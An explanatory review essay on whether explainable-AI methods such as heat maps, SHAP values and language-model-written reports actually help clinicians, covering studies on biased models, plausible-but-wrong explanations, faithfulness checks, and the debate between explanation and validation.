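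The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith published by the researchers' university, reports that unaided clinicians were right about 73% of the time. An unbiased model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

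These heat maps were implausible and, as far as one can tell, fairly faithful to the model. Clinicians therefore had the warning that a plausibility check is supposed to catch, but most of the damage happened anyway. The format may be partly responsible, since a bright patch over the ribs doesn't show that the model has inferred the patient's age.

### What the explanation adds to the prediction

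Clinicians often do better with a model's help, but most of the gain could come from the prediction itself. Four experiments allow a comparison.

| Task | Clinicians | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of respiratory failure | 457 | about 73% correct | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Reading brain scans | 35 | 82.5% correct | 87.7% correct | 88.5% correct |
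| Diagnosing skin disease | 153 | – | 25.8% improvement | 17.7% improvement |
| Setting an insulin dose | 8 | average error 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

In the last three rows, the difference between the final two columns was not statistically significant. The brain scan figures come from a review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, which rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In the brain scan experiment, neurosurgeons read 25 scans without AI, then with a prediction, then with a prediction and a gradient-based heat map.

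In the insulin experiment (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*), eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, and three specialists supplied the reference doses. The clinicians saw the same cases in each condition, at least a week apart, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Only the four junior clinicians became significantly more accurate.

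The clinicians' confidence rose more consistently than their accuracy. On a ten-point scale, confidence averaged 7.18 without AI, 7.79 with the recommended dose and 8.49 with the explanation as well. The senior clinicians also became more confident, although their accuracy hardly changed.

### Trust and compliance

Many studies measure only whether clinicians like or trust an explanation. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 evaluations with clinicians, most with fewer than 25 participants. Explanations generally raised trust and diagnostic confidence, but they often increased mental workload and didn't match how clinicians reason.

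For example, *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* showed 12 cardiologists reports that a language model had written from SHAP values for heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine would have been comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The cardiologists didn't have to make a diagnosis. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable, and because the survey included no wrong predictions, it couldn't show whether the reports would increase trust in those too. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did measure decisions, but all the advice was correct, so participants could have scored perfectly by always following it. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

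A thesis by Orlowska shows why these experiments need to include wrong advice. Clinicians used a model's predictions and explanations to decide whether COVID-19 patients should go home or to hospital. They followed the advice 86% of the time, though only half of the predictions were correct. Even if they followed every correct prediction, they followed at least 72% of the wrong ones. The compliance rate doesn't show that the explanations were responsible, because clinicians might have followed predictions without explanations just as often.

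A better measure is whether clinicians are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In the skin disease experiment, the explanations didn't make primary care physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did, but the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better.

### Plausible but wrong

The skin disease experiment comes closest to testing whether a plausible but wrong explanation causes errors. It included 623 lay people as well as the 153 physicians, and some participants received explanations written by a language model. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI's diagnosis was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only the diagnosis and by 21.1% if they also saw the explanation. The explanations often gave sensible-sounding reasons based on ambiguous skin features.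 MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, whereas wrong AI assistance did not mislead the clinicians.

So a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis made lay people more likely to err, but there is no sign that it did so for physicians. The error in that case was about the patient. An explanation can also accompany a correct prediction and misstate how the model reached it, as with the pneumonia patient whose predicted risk came from the number of lactate tests. A doctor's knowledge of skin lesions helps against the first kind of error but not the second, because nothing in the explanation is medically odd.

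He and colleagues also tested faulty explanations on ten cases. They shuffled the features and their contributions, and experts confirmed that none of the resulting explanations were medically plausible. The clinicians, who did not know this, benefited less from the AI than before, and junior clinicians could end up worse off. This shows that implausible explanations can mislead less experienced doctors, but the experiment did not test explanations that were plausible and false.

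Their standard explanations might be a better example of that. He and colleagues computed them with a regression similar to the one SHAP uses, but added penalties for results that contradict medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 to 3 units and his blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. With the penalty, the explanation showed it raising the dose, although the network was the same. Such a penalty can never improve the regression's fit to the network's outputs, and will usually make it worse. Another penalty stops the explanation from emphasising missing records, so the doctor is less likely to find out if the network relies on them.

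With the changes, the share of explanation items that experts judged correct in feature, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. The experts judged the items by medical guidelines, so this share measures plausibility.

Interviews suggest how clinicians could miss an explanation that is plausible but wrong. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician would ask for additional explanations if the SHAP values weren't immediately convincing. This is a sensible use of a doctor's time, but it means that convincing explanations get the least scrutiny. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, found that acceptance depended partly on whether the output agreed with existing clinical knowledge.

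### When a language model writes the explanation

Doctors tend to find bar charts of SHAP values hard to use, so researchers now use language models to turn the values into prose. The language model usually receives only the table of SHAP values, so it can't correct a table that misdescribes the network, and it can misreport a table that is right. If the table names the correct main feature for 80% of patients, the text reports the table correctly 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, both steps are correct for only 72% of patients.

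A language model can also make a false attribution more convincing by adding accurate medical facts. If a table wrongly attributes the pneumonia patient's prediction to lactate level, the model can add that high lactate suggests poor oxygen supply to the tissues.

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, built a system of this kind to predict death in hospital, a yes/no outcome, for intensive care patients with acute heart failure. Its language model writes explanations from the SHAP values, the patient's entries from a medical vocabulary, reference ranges for 18 features and the clinical notes. A second language model rated these explanations 0.85 overall and plain-text versions of the SHAP values 0.50.

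The texts scored 0.87 on "faithfulness" and the SHAP values only 0.51. This is odd, because the texts get their information about the predictor from the SHAP values and can hardly describe it better. The judge was asked whether an explanation reflected the inputs and contributors without inventing causes. The study did not change patients' records to check whether the predictor responded as the texts implied. On a stricter count, the texts got the name, value and direction all correct for only 61% of the items they were supposed to report.

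The prompt forbids any mention of SHAP or attribution. In the example Chandrasekaran and colleagues published, the closing summary combines the predictor's main features with the patient's cancer and vomiting of blood, then recommends early treatment to stabilise the circulation. A doctor reading it can't tell which findings raised the predicted risk. The attributions can't justify the treatment advice because they don't measure treatment effects.

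The polished texts also hide instability in the SHAP features. When the researchers added noise to the patient's values, the list of top features had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.24 with the original. But the texts mentioned almost the same clinical factors each time the language model rewrote them.

### Checking each claim against the model

Kamalov (2026) measured the two steps separately in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*. The network predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months, which is also a yes/no outcome. The main analysis left out 715 of 1,566 people because they were lost to follow-up, though a survival model could have used most of their data.

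The analysis focused on 307 people with complete records. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly inputs (an MRI scan, an amyloid PET scan, spinal fluid tests and a genetic test), then restored them to see what changed.

Between 12% and 23% of the total attribution went to tests the patient had never had, depending on how the network handled missing inputs. When all four tests were missing, the share was 28% to 45%. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and considers it unfaithful, but it may be faithful to what the network computes. If the software fills in an average PET result, the network does use that number. The attribution then describes the network correctly but misleads a doctor who takes it as a finding about the patient.

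Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports from these attributions. Another program split the reports into individual claims and checked them. The main results for the three smaller, openly available models and for the commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5 were these:

| Prompt | Missing tests acknowledged: open models | Missing tests acknowledged: Sonnet | Correct on whether a missing test would matter: open models | Correct on whether a missing test would matter: Sonnet |
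|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of missing tests | 48% | 90% | 39% | 17% |
| Missing tests named | 88% | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 85% | 95% | 41% | 82% |
| Template, with failed claims sent back | 84% | 95% | 69% | 99.9% |

A test counted as important if restoring its result changed the predicted risk by at least ten percentage points. The open models mostly exaggerated the value of missing tests, while Sonnet mostly treated them as unimportant. One open model's report presented all four missing tests as reassuring negative findings.

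The 99.9% figure is less useful than it looks, because checking such a claim requires the result of the missing test. Kamalov had those results, since the tests had only been hidden, but nobody can run the check for a real patient who has not had a PET scan. A hospital could instead feed the network a range of PET results from similar patients and report how often the prediction changes by ten points.

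The open models also made mistakes about the tests that patients did have. About 13% of their claims about whether a feature raised or lowered the risk contradicted the attributions. With nearly nine such claims per report, 57% of the reports written without special instructions contained at least one error of direction or fact. Sending failed claims back to the models didn't make their claims about direction more accurate, because the checking program missed most of those claims. In a sample of reports, the program found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language model acting as judge found 8,615 about direction alone. A report labelled "verified" could still say that a protective feature was harmful.

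Sonnet made almost no errors of this kind, though the judges were models from the same company. A memory clinic physician did review 50 reports annotated by one of those models and confirmed every annotation unchanged. The annotations may have been excellent, or the physician may have been inclined to accept them.

Kamalov also reports that each unit of phantom attribution doubled the odds that an open model would cite a missing test as evidence, where a unit is the whole range from none of the attribution to all of it. Going from the best method of handling missing inputs (12% phantom attribution) to the worst (23%) would therefore raise the odds by only about 8%. Even a perfect score on the checks of direction would show only that the text matches the attributions, not that the attributions match the network.

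### Can an explanation vouch for one decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explainability methods cannot be relied on for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve the goals people associate with explanations, and they warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. Babic and colleagues made a similar argument at the time, using the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that a post-hoc explanation has made a model clearer (quoted in Health Exec, *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

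Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection about single patients applies mostly to images. A highlighted area of a scan may show a kidney, but we don't know whether the model recognised it as one. In a health record, they argue, each feature has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction may be able to judge whether it is sensible.

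This reply understates the problem with records, where a clear label may not show whether the network used a test's result or its timing. A clear explanation can also fail to alert doctors to bias. If the biased pneumonia model of Jabbour and colleagues had used records instead of X-rays, an accurate explanation would have listed the patient's age first. Doctors know that pneumonia is more dangerous in old age, so this explanation might have worried them even less than a heat map over the bones.

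Cinà and colleagues are more convincing on the uses of explanations before a model reaches patients. They argue that developers can discard a model whose explanations are clinically implausible before spending money on a trial. Doctors who keep seeing strange explanations can report them. They point out that an explanation is only one piece of evidence alongside scans and blood tests. They also agree that explanations can't replace validation and that a simple, readable model is preferable where possible. They compare the misuse of explanations with the misuse of p-values, which is a reason for better training, not for abandoning significance tests. But training doctors to interpret explanations won't enable them to tell from an explanation alone whether it describes the model.

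Validation has limits too. A network that relies on the number of lactate tests will do well at any hospital with the same testing habits, and only data from a hospital that tests differently would reveal the problem. Validation also measures performance over a group of patients, so a C-index of 0.80 at ten hospitals is a good reason to consider using a network, but it doesn't show whether the prediction for a particular patient is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues are right that current explanations can't show that either, but validation is at least based on what happened to real patients.
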